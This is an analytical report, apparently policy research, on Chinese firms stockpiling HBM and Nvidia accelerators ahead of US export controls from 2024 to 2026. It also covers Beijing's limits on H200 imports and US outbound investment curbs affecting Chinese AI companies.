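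Companies expected BIS's rule in August 2024, but it did not appear until December. It took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with its HBM controls until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China directly with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

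Seven million stacks is far more than Huawei could have used immediately. Patel and colleagues estimate its 2025 output at 653,000 units of the Ascend 910C, its best accelerator at the time, which uses eight stacks. That output requires 5.2 million stacks, or about 7.5 million if three in ten finished units fail, as Grunewald and Akula assume in their own estimate for Chinese chips. One month's purchases were therefore roughly a year's supply. This agrees with a CSIS report, summarised by TrendForce, that Huawei thought it had enough HBM in stock for a year's production. Growing demand for Chinese accelerators can explain why purchases rose during 2024, but not why buyers took a year's supply in the last month before they lost access.

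The 7 million figure is less certain than the early buying itself. It comes from a single research firm that argues for stricter controls, and Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung shipped as much as it could "in that one quarter". Shipping 7 million stacks over three months would mean about 2.3 million a month. Samsung could hardly have made 7 million extra stacks in four weeks, so either many were already in storage or the figure covers more than a month. The quantity would still be large either way.

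Grunewald and Akula divide the stockpile into 6 million stacks bought from Samsung during nine months of official signals and 7 million bought in the final month. The 6 million equals Patel and colleagues' total of 13 million minus the last month's purchases, so it does not independently confirm that total. The total also includes stacks from other suppliers, so Samsung's own deliveries before the announcement would have been only 4.4 million.

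Grunewald and Akula estimate that the final 7 million stacks were worth over $1 billion. A few weeks' delay in enforcing the rule let Chinese companies buy enough of a scarce part for up to 900,000 accelerators, or fewer if some units fail. More memory arrived later inside simple chips designed so that buyers in China could remove it, but this was evasion rather than early buying.

### The A800 and H800

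Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rule by making slower versions of the A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the new limits. In mid-October 2023, BIS announced a revised rule that covered both chips. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) cites a Wall Street Journal article reporting that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had by then ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024.

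The $5 billion in orders is weak evidence of early buying by itself. Nvidia's chips were in short supply worldwide in 2023, and a company that wanted them in 2024 had to order well in advance. The three companies may also have ordered more than they needed in case the limits changed, but we can't tell how much more from the total. Most of the chips had not yet left Nvidia when BIS announced the rule, so the orders were not a stockpile.

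Events after the announcement are better evidence. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, a month after it was announced. Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and tried to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. But on 24 October it disclosed that the government had told it the restrictions applied immediately, which left about a week, instead of a month, to ship those chips early. Neither Nvidia nor the buyers disclosed how many it delivered in that time.

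Nvidia told Fortune that the new controls would not have a meaningful effect in the near term, because demand elsewhere was high and it was allocating its chips among many customers.

### The H20: orders and deliveries

Nvidia cut performance further in its next chip for China, the H20, which it launched in the first half of 2024. The H20 has far less computing power than the H100 but more memory, and it runs finished AI models well. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 in case Washington restricted the H20 too. In early 2025 they asked Nvidia for about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible and ideally by the end of May.

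On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence. Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) confirms that the company had no grace period to sell its stock. Press reports and Nvidia's accounts give different amounts for the H20 trade around that date because they measure different things. The second row of the table comes from an article by The Information.

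| Source | What the figure covers | $ billion |
|---|---|---:|
| Nikkei Asia | Rush orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in early 2025 | over 12 |
| The Information | Orders by Chinese companies, including those three, January to March 2025 | at least 16 |
| Nvidia | Sales between 27 January and 9 April | 4.6 |
| Nvidia | Further sales it could not deliver by 27 April | 2.5 |
| Nvidia | Expected loss of sales from May to July | 8.0 |

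The two order totals are compatible, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could have placed about $12 billion of the $16 billion in orders, with other Chinese companies placing the rest. Adding the totals could therefore count the same orders twice. Both are minimums from anonymous sources, so neither is exact.

Nvidia's accounts make the larger total more credible. The sales it made, the sales it could not complete and the sales it expected to lose add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion The Information reported. However, Nvidia's forecast for May to July may include chips that customers had not yet ordered.

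Deliveries were much smaller. If 1 million chips cost $12 billion, or about $12,000 each, Nvidia's $4.6 billion of sales amounted to some 380,000 chips. TechNode, summarising Nikkei's report in Japanese, wrote that the three companies had "secured" a million H20s, but according to Nikkei Asia's English article, they had asked for that many and received fewer.

The same price gives a rough upper limit on how much the rush to buy added to their stocks. At a million chips a year, the three companies needed about 200,000 for the ten weeks from 27 January to 9 April. Even if they received every H20 Nvidia sold in that period, they gained only about 180,000 beyond current needs, or just over two months' supply. This leaves out chips they had stocked in 2024. Nvidia also said China's share of its data centre revenue had fallen from the previous quarter. Total data centre revenue was growing, so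 the value of sales to China may not have fallen, but the smaller share gives no sign that deliveries surged as orders did.

Buyers still seem to have been comfortable for a while. An executive at one of their suppliers said ByteDance and Alibaba were calm after the cut-off and still determined to build more data centres that year. Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*, citing the Financial Times, reports that industry executives claimed to have enough Nvidia chips to continue AI development until early 2026. These executives had a reason to reassure investors, and how long such a stock lasts depends on how quickly computing needs grow.

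### Whether DeepSeek explains the orders

Chinese companies also had a strong commercial reason to buy H20s in early 2025. DeepSeek's new models became very popular that January, and companies across China began offering them to their own users. In February, Tencent started adding DeepSeek to WeChat, its messaging and payments app, which greatly increased its need for computing power. The H20 is best suited to running models for millions of people, so this demand would have led to large orders even if nobody had expected a ban.

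The requested delivery dates are better evidence of early buying than the size of the orders. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted a year's supply within about five months, and a company expecting steady access would have less reason to pay for next winter's chips in spring. Orders for that single chip reached $16 billion in three months, nearly as much as the $17 billion Nvidia made from sales of all its products to China in the year to January 2025. But if customers had wanted those chips spread over the following year, the orders would have implied no growth on the previous year's business.

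Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by 73 per cent over the year to April 2025. If its sales to China had grown at the same rate, they would have been about $7.4 billion a quarter, less than half the reported orders. The remaining orders, worth more than $8 billion, would then reflect DeepSeek's effect on demand, early buying and anything else specific to China. This estimate is crude because it compares orders with sales and includes products other than accelerators. It also does not separate early buying from the effect of DeepSeek, which was probably strongest in China.

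The three companies began to prepare in 2024, before DeepSeek's success increased demand, so fear of a ban was already influencing their plans. A senior executive at a large Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that every major Chinese tech company had stockpiled H20s because the industry widely expected a ban. He added that the chip was still legal and performed well, so "why not?" Stockpiling added little cost for a company that would soon need the chips anyway.

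DeepSeek therefore probably explains much of the increase in Chinese companies' demand for chips, while fear of a ban explains why they wanted the chips by May. The two motives also reinforced each other, because a company that expects its needs to double has more to lose from a ban and so will order more chips early. Later sales cannot show how much each motive contributed, because the licence requirement stopped the trade.

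### What the H20 cost Nvidia

A chip that Nvidia designs to fit just below a limit is an obvious target when BIS next revises the rule. The A800 lasted about a year before the October 2023 rule covered it, and the H20 lasted slightly longer. Both buyers and Nvidia could learn from this pattern. Nvidia could limit its losses from a ban by making fewer chips for China, but it would then lose sales if the ban came late or not at all.

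The decision depends on what an unsold chip is worth. Let p be the price in China, c the cost of making the chip, s the value of what Nvidia can recover if it cannot ship it, and q the probability of shipping it in time. Making the chip pays on average when:

q × p + (1 − q) × s > c, or q > (c − s) / (p − s)

The H20's price was about $12,000. If it cost $5,000 to make and contained $1,000 of reusable parts, it was worth making when the chance of shipping it in time was above 36 per cent. The A800 and H800 were worth making at an even lower chance, because Nvidia could recover much more if they could not ship, by using the capacity for chips that other customers wanted. A deposit that the buyer forfeits would lower the required chance further. Nvidia could therefore reasonably have filled its customers' rush orders even if it thought a ban was more likely than not.

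The ban came too soon for that to pay off. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for supplies it had committed to buy. In April it had expected to lose $5.5 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025), but it found other uses for some of the materials. Without the charge, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) would have been 71.3 per cent instead of 61 per cent. If the H20 earned the company's usual margin, the $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the ban brought in about $3.3 billion of gross profit, less than the charge.

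An investor quoted by Fortune thought the notice had caught Nvidia "a little blindsided". Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, said on the earnings call that the written-down stock and purchase commitments were tied to orders received before 9 April. So Nvidia had prepared to supply customers who were hurrying to beat a ban, rather than simply misjudging ordinary demand. It had to absorb much of the cost when the ban came first. The timing may have surprised Nvidia, but its largest Chinese customers had been preparing for such a ban since the previous year.

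Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the same call that the company could not reduce the performance of the H20's generation of chips any further to comply with export controls, though it was exploring limited ways to compete in China. Patel and colleagues later described reports of a possible version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China. The remaining H20s had no market outside China, so Nvidia could sell them only if the US government changed its mind. Within months the government signalled that it would license H20 exports, but by then Beijing was pressing Chinese technology companies not to buy them.

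## China's own chips and Beijing's limits on stockpiling, 2024 to 2026

From mid-2025 Chinese companies needed the consent of both Washington and Beijing to buy Nvidia's chips. Washington was again willing to license some of them, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and let in very few H200s. Chinese officials wanted data centres to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and in at least one case they intervened to stop companies from stocking up before the rules were settled. Domestic chips have gained market share, but production problems and memory shortages limit their supply.

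### Why a state may want less early buying than its companies

A company that imports an Nvidia accelerator gets all of the computing power but shares the drawbacks with other Chinese companies, because a Chinese chipmaker might have won the order. Chinese chipmakers need sales to fund their next designs and customers to find faults in their software. Later buyers benefit from those sales and fixes without paying for them, so a company choosing a supplier has little reason to take that benefit into account. Stockpiling adds to the problem, because a customer with a year's stock of Nvidia chips may not need a Chinese supplier for a year.

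Let v be the value of an imported chip to the company, c its price, d the harm to the rest of the industry when a domestic chipmaker loses an order, and s the chance that the import displaces such an order. The company gains from buying when v > c, but the country as a whole gains only when:

v > c + s × d

In an invented example, a chip costs $30,000, is worth $45,000 to the company buying it, and does $25,000 of harm if it displaces a domestic order. The company gains $15,000 either way, so it always wants the chip, but the government should want the purchase only if the chance of displacement is below 60 per cent.

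If Chinese chipmakers already sell every chip they can make, imports displace almost no domestic sales today, and limiting imports mainly deprives the country of computing power. Chinese AI developers were short of computing power in 2026, which weakens the case for limits. But chipmakers decide how much capacity to build years ahead, and they may build less if they expect customers to return to Nvidia whenever the US government allows it.

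Beijing has also cited security. The US government takes a 25 per cent charge on H200 sales, and the chips have to pass through US territory so that it can collect the charge. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Chinese officials worry that the chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities. The charge also makes the H200 more expensive, which gives Chinese chipmakers a little protection without any action by Beijing.

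### From advice to a halt on orders

In September 2024 Chinese regulators advised AI companies against buying the H20, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024). The H20 was then the most powerful chip Nvidia could lawfully sell in China. On the next trading day, shares in Cambricon, which designs accelerators, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, rose by 20 per cent, the most the exchange allows. Investors may have expected orders to move to Chinese chips, but the rise is weak evidence of this because the whole Chinese market jumped that day after the government announced a stimulus.

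Despite the advice, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rushed to order H20s in early 2025. Companies short of computing power were evidently more worried about losing access to the H20 than about displeasing the regulators.

Beijing took a firmer line on Nvidia chips after Washington promised in July 2025 to license the H20 again. It stopped its largest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia processor made for China, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on the discussion site SoylentNews. The stated reason was that Chinese chips now matched Nvidia's products for China. That was harder to argue about the H200, which President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026) puts the H200's performance at about six times that of the H20 and describes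 Huawei's products as close to the H20.

Alibaba and ByteDance were each preparing to order more than 200,000 H200s. In early January 2026 Beijing asked some technology companies to halt their orders while it decided whether to allow the chip and on what conditions. The aim was to discourage a rush to stockpile before the decision, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, which relays a report by The Information. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that week that he did not expect China to announce its approval and would treat purchase orders as the sign of it.

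The report relies on unnamed sources, but it states the motive unusually directly. In early 2025, Chinese companies rushed to buy H20 chips before Washington stopped them. In the January 2026 case the report describes, they had to worry that either Washington or Beijing could withdraw its permission.

### After the US rule of 15 January 2026

The new US policy came with conditions that made large purchases difficult. Besides limiting performance and volume, BIS required an American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment before it left the United States. This testing would not have reassured the Chinese government, which already suspected tampering. The exporter had to certify that making the chips would not take foundry capacity from US customers, and had to list any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely. The recipient had to screen its own customers.

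Chinese customs officers had been blocking H200s, according to MPost. In late January, during a visit by Huang, Beijing approved the first applications, from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Gains Pre-Market* (2026), citing Reuters, says regulators had not yet settled the conditions. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each H200.

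By May the US Commerce Department had cleared 10 Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Reuters attributed that guidance to unspecified changes on the US side. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that month that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China.

In July Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to state how many chips it needed and why, and that strong demand helped persuade officials. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of AI training chips while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

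ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 chips in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips each company was licensed to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power supply to run them. By November a large stock had built up there (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

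| 2026 | What the figure covers | H200 chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| January | Chinese companies' orders for delivery in 2026 | over 2,000,000 | Asianet Newsable |
| January | Chips Nvidia had available | about 700,000 | Asianet Newsable |
| January | Purchases that Beijing conditionally approved | over 400,000 | Asianet Newsable |
| May | US permission for 10 companies, at up to 75,000 each | up to 750,000 | Engadget |
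| July | Expected total of Beijing's approvals | under 200,000 | The Straits Times |
| November | Chips in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland | about 600,000 | CNA |
| November | Chips obtained by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 | CNA |

Washington would not have allowed Nvidia to ship all 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered either. Its rule limited shipments to China to half of those to US users, so Nvidia would have needed to ship 4 million H200s to American customers first. But by the summer, Beijing's limit was much tighter. If five companies received 10,000 chips each, 50,000 reached the mainland through this channel, or 2.5 per cent of those orders.

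### The position in late 2026

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of the same generation to China. It did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts Nvidia's sales of these products to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that the $2.4 billion covers every licensed product of that generation, though some outlets attributed all of it to the H200.

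These sales are hard to reconcile with the reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 H200s, less than a sixth of that number. Nvidia had earned nothing from the chip in China by May, so earlier sales are unlikely to explain most of the difference. Nvidia or its distributors might still own many of the chips, in which case Nvidia might not yet have counted them as sales. The 600,000 figure could also be too high, since it comes from two unnamed people. It is safer to conclude only that a substantial number of chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

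If the total is roughly right, the end of shipments might have little immediate effect. Hong Kong would hold three times as many H200s as Beijing was considering approving in July, so Chinese officials could carry out that plan without another delivery if US licences still allowed the transfer. Chinese companies would have a stockpile that they could not use without their own government's permission. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the chips even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

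Prices suggest that import limits left the mainland short of chips. By the end of October, a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Small numbers of chips were also arriving through intermediaries, who could profit from the higher mainland prices. However, the price figures come from a single source, and a worldwide memory shortage probably raised server prices everywhere.

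Companies also placed large orders for a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which complies with the US limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, more than twice the value of the reported H20 orders of early 2025. The companies may have been stocking up before either government restricted this product too, or buying a substitute for the H200s they could not get. The size of the order doesn't show which, and the cards may not have arrived.

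Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 policy, resigned in November and returned on the 23rd, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026). Nvidia may be more likely to resume shipments with him in charge, but Beijing's limit would remain.

### What changing suppliers requires

A company that gives up Nvidia's chips has to change its software as well as its hardware. AI developers usually write their models in general-purpose frameworks, which call small programs tuned to a particular processor. For Nvidia chips, these programs run on CUDA, a software platform Nvidia has built up over many years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. To move a model to a new chip, engineers replace the parts that depend on CUDA, adapt the software that lets thousands of chips exchange data, and rewrite whatever runs slowly.

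Engineers then have to validate the result, because the two systems can round numbers differently and small errors can accumulate over a long training run. They run the same model on both systems, compare the answers, and run the new system under load long enough to see how often it fails. Validation is easier for inference (running a finished model), because a company can move one model at a time and send users back to the old system if something goes wrong. Training a large model may tie up thousands of chips for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run.

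Beijing's July policy fits this difference, since it allowed H200s for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance had reportedly divided its work in much the same way in 2024. According to Meyer, it was using Huawei's Ascend 910B for inference. Reuters sources said it also planned to train a model on the chip, which would have been a much harder task. ByteDance denied that it was working on a new model. One source said Huawei was delivering the chips too slowly for ByteDance's needs.

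Slow deliveries suggest that limited chip production, as well as software, was holding ByteDance back. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and had to redesign its AI chips so that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, could make them. This delayed Huawei by two years. SMIC then had production problems. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and each faulty chip takes up capacity that it cannot easily replace.

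An accelerator also needs HBM, so its output depends on whichever part is scarcer:

finished accelerators = (1 − f) × min(L, M / m)

L is the number of accelerators the foundry can supply with working processors, M is the number of memory stacks available, m is the number of stacks in each accelerator, and f is the share of assembled units that fail. When memory is the scarcer part, doubling the foundry's output of processors does not increase the number of finished accelerators.

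This limit could apply once the memory that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024 runs out. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs uses eight stacks of memory. If three in ten units fail, the estimated 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.14 million working units. Huawei's estimated 2025 output of 653,000 would have left memory for about 485,000 more, or nine months' production at the same rate. On these assumptions, the stockpile would have run out around September 2026, or sooner if other Chinese companies used much of it and later if Huawei found new supplies.

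Reports from mid-2026 are consistent with this estimate. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) describes a shift in the main bottleneck from computing power to HBM supply. The Chinese memory maker CXMT stood to benefit, and the machines it stockpiled in 2024 may now help replace the memory that other companies bought early and have since used.

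The figure of 653,000 units is a rough estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. It is close to the reported number of H200s in stock in Hong Kong, although Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities. Gao reports only that many companies were evaluating accelerators from Cambricon and Hygon, another Chinese designer. Companies usually evaluate a chip before placing a large order, so this shows interest in the two suppliers but not how many chips they can deliver.

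### The survey of 60 executives

The evidence that Chinese companies were evaluating these chips comes from a Bloomberg Intelligence survey published in July 2026. The 60 executives surveyed, from Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, expected to spend 46 per cent of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30 per cent at the time of the survey.

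A 16-percentage-point increase is large, even for so small a survey. If the executives' answers typically differed from the average by 25 points, a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 6 points. But nothing in the published account suggests that the sample was random. The industries covered also matter, because much of the demand for accelerators comes from a few internet companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Unless the survey weighted answers by spending, a retailer with a small budget counted as much as a bank with a large one.

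The result also doesn't mean these companies will buy fewer foreign chips. If domestic products rise from 30 to 46 per cent of a company's budget, foreign products fall from 70 to 54 per cent. But if the budget also grows by 30 per cent, the company still spends about the same amount on foreign chips. Growth of that size is plausible, since 80 per cent of the executives said their infrastructure spending was over budget that year, mostly because of AI projects.

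The executives were also describing plans, and they answered before news of the July H200 approvals. Some may have preferred Chinese chips, while others may have expected Nvidia's to be unavailable or their government to disapprove of buying them. In the same month Gao reported a government-led plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80 per cent of core technologies such as chips. A company hoping for a share of that money would have reason to plan for domestic chips regardless of US export policy.

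### Did export controls speed up substitution?

Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s once Washington was willing to allow them, so many evidently still wanted Nvidia's products. Those who think the controls sped up China's move to its own chips can cite these orders, since without the controls companies would have had little reason to spend engineers' time on Huawei's software. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which Meyer describes as a major technology lobbying group, argued in 2024 that US efforts to slow China were unlikely to work in the long run. Its members may have an interest in selling to China, but the orders support its view that companies would not have changed suppliers unprompted.

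The opposing view is that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency and that the controls made it harder to achieve. The Made in China 2025 industrial plan and the first state chip funds predate the accelerator controls by years. Beijing advised companies against buying the H20 while it was still legal to do so, and it limited imports of the H200 after Washington loosened its rules. If substitution had been only a response to US restrictions, it should have slowed when the restrictions eased. Huawei's two-year delay, SMIC's production problems and the shortage of HBM suggest that the controls reduced the number of chips China could make.

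The H200 episode is good evidence that Beijing will support domestic chips even when better foreign ones are available. But Beijing might have supported them less if Washington had never cut off ZTE, Huawei or the buyers of A100s. Officials who had seen those bans could reasonably have regarded the H200 licences as temporary, and Nvidia's halt in November would have confirmed their suspicion.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all controls alike. A ban on finished accelerators gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while a ban on chipmaking machines or memory limits what those chipmakers can produce. The United States imposed both kinds, so it probably increased demand for Chinese chips while reducing their supply. The threat of a ban can encourage substitution more than the ban itself, because customers have a reason to test a second supplier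 while chipmakers can still buy foreign machines and memory. CXMT stockpiled machines and Huawei stockpiled HBM in such periods between a threat and a ban.

Market shares are a poor way to settle the question, because when Nvidia's share of the Chinese market reportedly fell from 95 per cent to almost nothing, Chinese chipmakers' share would have risen even if they made no more chips than before. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If new US rules removed both sources and nothing replaced them, the share from domestic chips and lawful imports would rise from about 60 to 100 per cent, while China's total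 computing power would fall by about 40 per cent.

Researchers would learn more from monthly figures for working accelerators, adjusted for performance, together with SMIC's yields and the memory available to each chipmaker. If the share of faulty chips fell at the same pace before and after an export control on chipmaking machines, that control probably did little to slow progress. The dates when companies began moving software to Chinese chips would help show what prompted them. A surge in these moves after a US threat, but not after Beijing's advice of September 2024, would support the view that controls sped up the switch to Chinese chips. So would a fall in orders for Chinese chips when H200 licences became available, if it came before Beijing told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

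## Raising money and moving companies before investment curbs, 2023 to 2026

Chinese AI companies face investment curbs that limit the money they can raise, in addition to export controls on what they can buy. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has banned some American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and required investors to report others. Investors had almost 17 months' warning of these rules, far more than chip buyers usually get. Some large venture capital firms separated from their Chinese businesses in that time, and Chinese AI companies began to move abroad. Few of them have said they were preparing for the rules.

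### The cost of buying early

A company that buys a year's supply of chips at once has to find the money for all of them up front. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed $12 billion of rush orders for H20 chips. If they would otherwise have spread these purchases evenly over a year, they were trying to buy the average chip six months early. At an assumed interest rate of 5 per cent, financing this would cost about $300 million, which companies of their size can easily afford.

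A start-up that raises money once a year may not have the cash to buy chips early, even if it is sure an export control is coming. Losing its American investors before the control takes effect would therefore reduce the number of chips it could stockpile. Once the control limits what the company can buy, extra money helps much less, as DeepSeek had found by 2024.

### Seventeen months of warning

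Some members of Congress had wanted to restrict American investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. President Biden ordered the Treasury to do so in August 2023. The early dates below come from Holland & Knight's *Treasury Department Issues Long-Awaited Proposed Rule On Outbound Investment Screening* (2024), and the final rule's dates come from Nixon Peabody's *US outbound investment security program* (2024).

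| Date | Step | What investors could now expect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2023 | Executive order | Limits on investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI |
| 14 August 2023 | Advance notice | A ban on some deals and a duty to report others |
| 21 June 2024 | Proposed rule | Draft definitions and exceptions |
| 15 November 2024 | Final rule published | The exact text and starting date |
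| 2 January 2025 | Rule in force | |
| 18 December 2025 | COINS Act signed | Wider rules by March 2027 |
| 22 October 2026 | New proposed rule | A ban on investing in almost any Chinese AI developer |

By mid-2024 investors could predict most of the first rule. The Treasury expected to finish it by the end of the year, and *Treasury Proposes Rule To Limit Outbound Investments In AI And Other Technologies* (2024), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicted few changes to the draft.

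The rule in force bans American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that train a system with more than 10^25 operations. Investors must report certain other deals, including those involving systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that estimate, DeepSeek's V3 model, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This falls between the two thresholds, so if compute were the only test, an American investor could have bought a stake in DeepSeek and reported it afterwards.

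Investors soon had reason to expect stricter rules. Within weeks of the programme's start, the Trump administration announced plans to expand it, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025). Congress then passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which gave the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations. Mondaq's *Changes To The Outbound Investment Rule On The Horizon* advised investors to consider these future rules when choosing investments, because they might still hold their stakes when the rules took effect. Lawyers therefore expected the change, though this advice doesn't show whether their clients acted on it.

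The October 2026 proposal would drop the compute thresholds and ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, as Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains. A company that builds a product on someone else's model would count as a developer. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions unusually broad for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

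The proposal also gives investors a reason to hurry. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists an exception for binding capital commitments made before the new rule takes effect, although the existing rule may still cover them. An investor could therefore sign before the deadline and pay afterwards, whereas a chip buyer also needs the goods to ship in time. If investors are using this exception, commitments to Chinese companies that the current rule does not cover should rise before March 2027. It is too early to tell whether they have.

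### Sequoia's separation from its China business

Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, announced in June 2023 that it would split into three independent firms. Its Chinese business became HongShan, also known as HSG. The press had already been reporting for months on plans for an order like the one Biden issued two months after the announcement. GGV Capital, another American firm with large Chinese investments, announced a similar split in September.

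Sequoia said it split because its businesses were competing with each other through their investments, the shared name confused people and a global firm had become too complex to run. It did not cite US investment rules. It also separated from its business in India and South-East Asia, which faced no such rules, and this supports its explanation. But conflicts between the businesses had existed for years, and the approaching order could explain why Sequoia acted in 2023. Fear of the rules probably influenced the decision, but the public evidence for this is mostly the timing.

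The split only partly freed HongShan from the rules, which apply to "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. The rules don't bind other managers, but they still cover American pension funds and universities that invest in a foreign fund. The 2026 proposal keeps an exception for investors who commit no more than $2 million, or who have a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use their money for a banned deal. HongShan therefore needs money from outside the United States to invest freely in Chinese AI.

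### The fall in American venture funding

American venture investment in China had already fallen before the order, from about $33 billion in 2021 to less than $10 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook, a data company. These figures cover every industry. In 2022, interest rates rose, venture funding fell around the world, and China had strict lockdowns. Beijing's campaign against its large internet companies had also made it harder for investors to sell their stakes at a profit. These conditions can explain most of the fall without investment curbs.

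No systematic study appears to have measured how much American investors cut funding for Chinese AI because they expected the rule. A researcher could compare Chinese AI start-ups with Chinese biotechnology start-ups, which faced many of the same economic conditions but which the outbound programme did not cover before the 2026 proposal. If anticipation mattered, AI funding should have fallen more than biotechnology funding after August 2023. Dates of individual deals would show whether some investors instead rushed to close before January 2025. The comparison would be imperfect because American lawmakers were also threatening Chinese biotechnology companies in 2024 and AI was attracting far more interest worldwide.

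Investors sent the Treasury only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. Many may have stopped making deals they would have had to report, but such deals may also have been rare to begin with or gone unreported. The Treasury imposed its first penalty, $200,000, on Amidi, the parent company of the start-up investor Plug and Play, because a Chinese fund Amidi controlled did not report a $92,500 investment in Noematrix, an AI and robotics company. The fund invested in April 2025, three months after the rule took effect, so at least one American-controlled investor was still making small deals. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) dates the fine to July 2026, while National Law Review says the Treasury announced it on 7 October.

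### Manus moves to Singapore

A start-up can also try to keep its American investors by leaving China. The video company HeyGen moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles. Manus is the better-documented case because two governments took an interest in it.

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the agent in March 2025. In April, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and the US Treasury reportedly inquired about the deal. That summer Manus became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the company kept only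 its core technical staff and closed its service in China.

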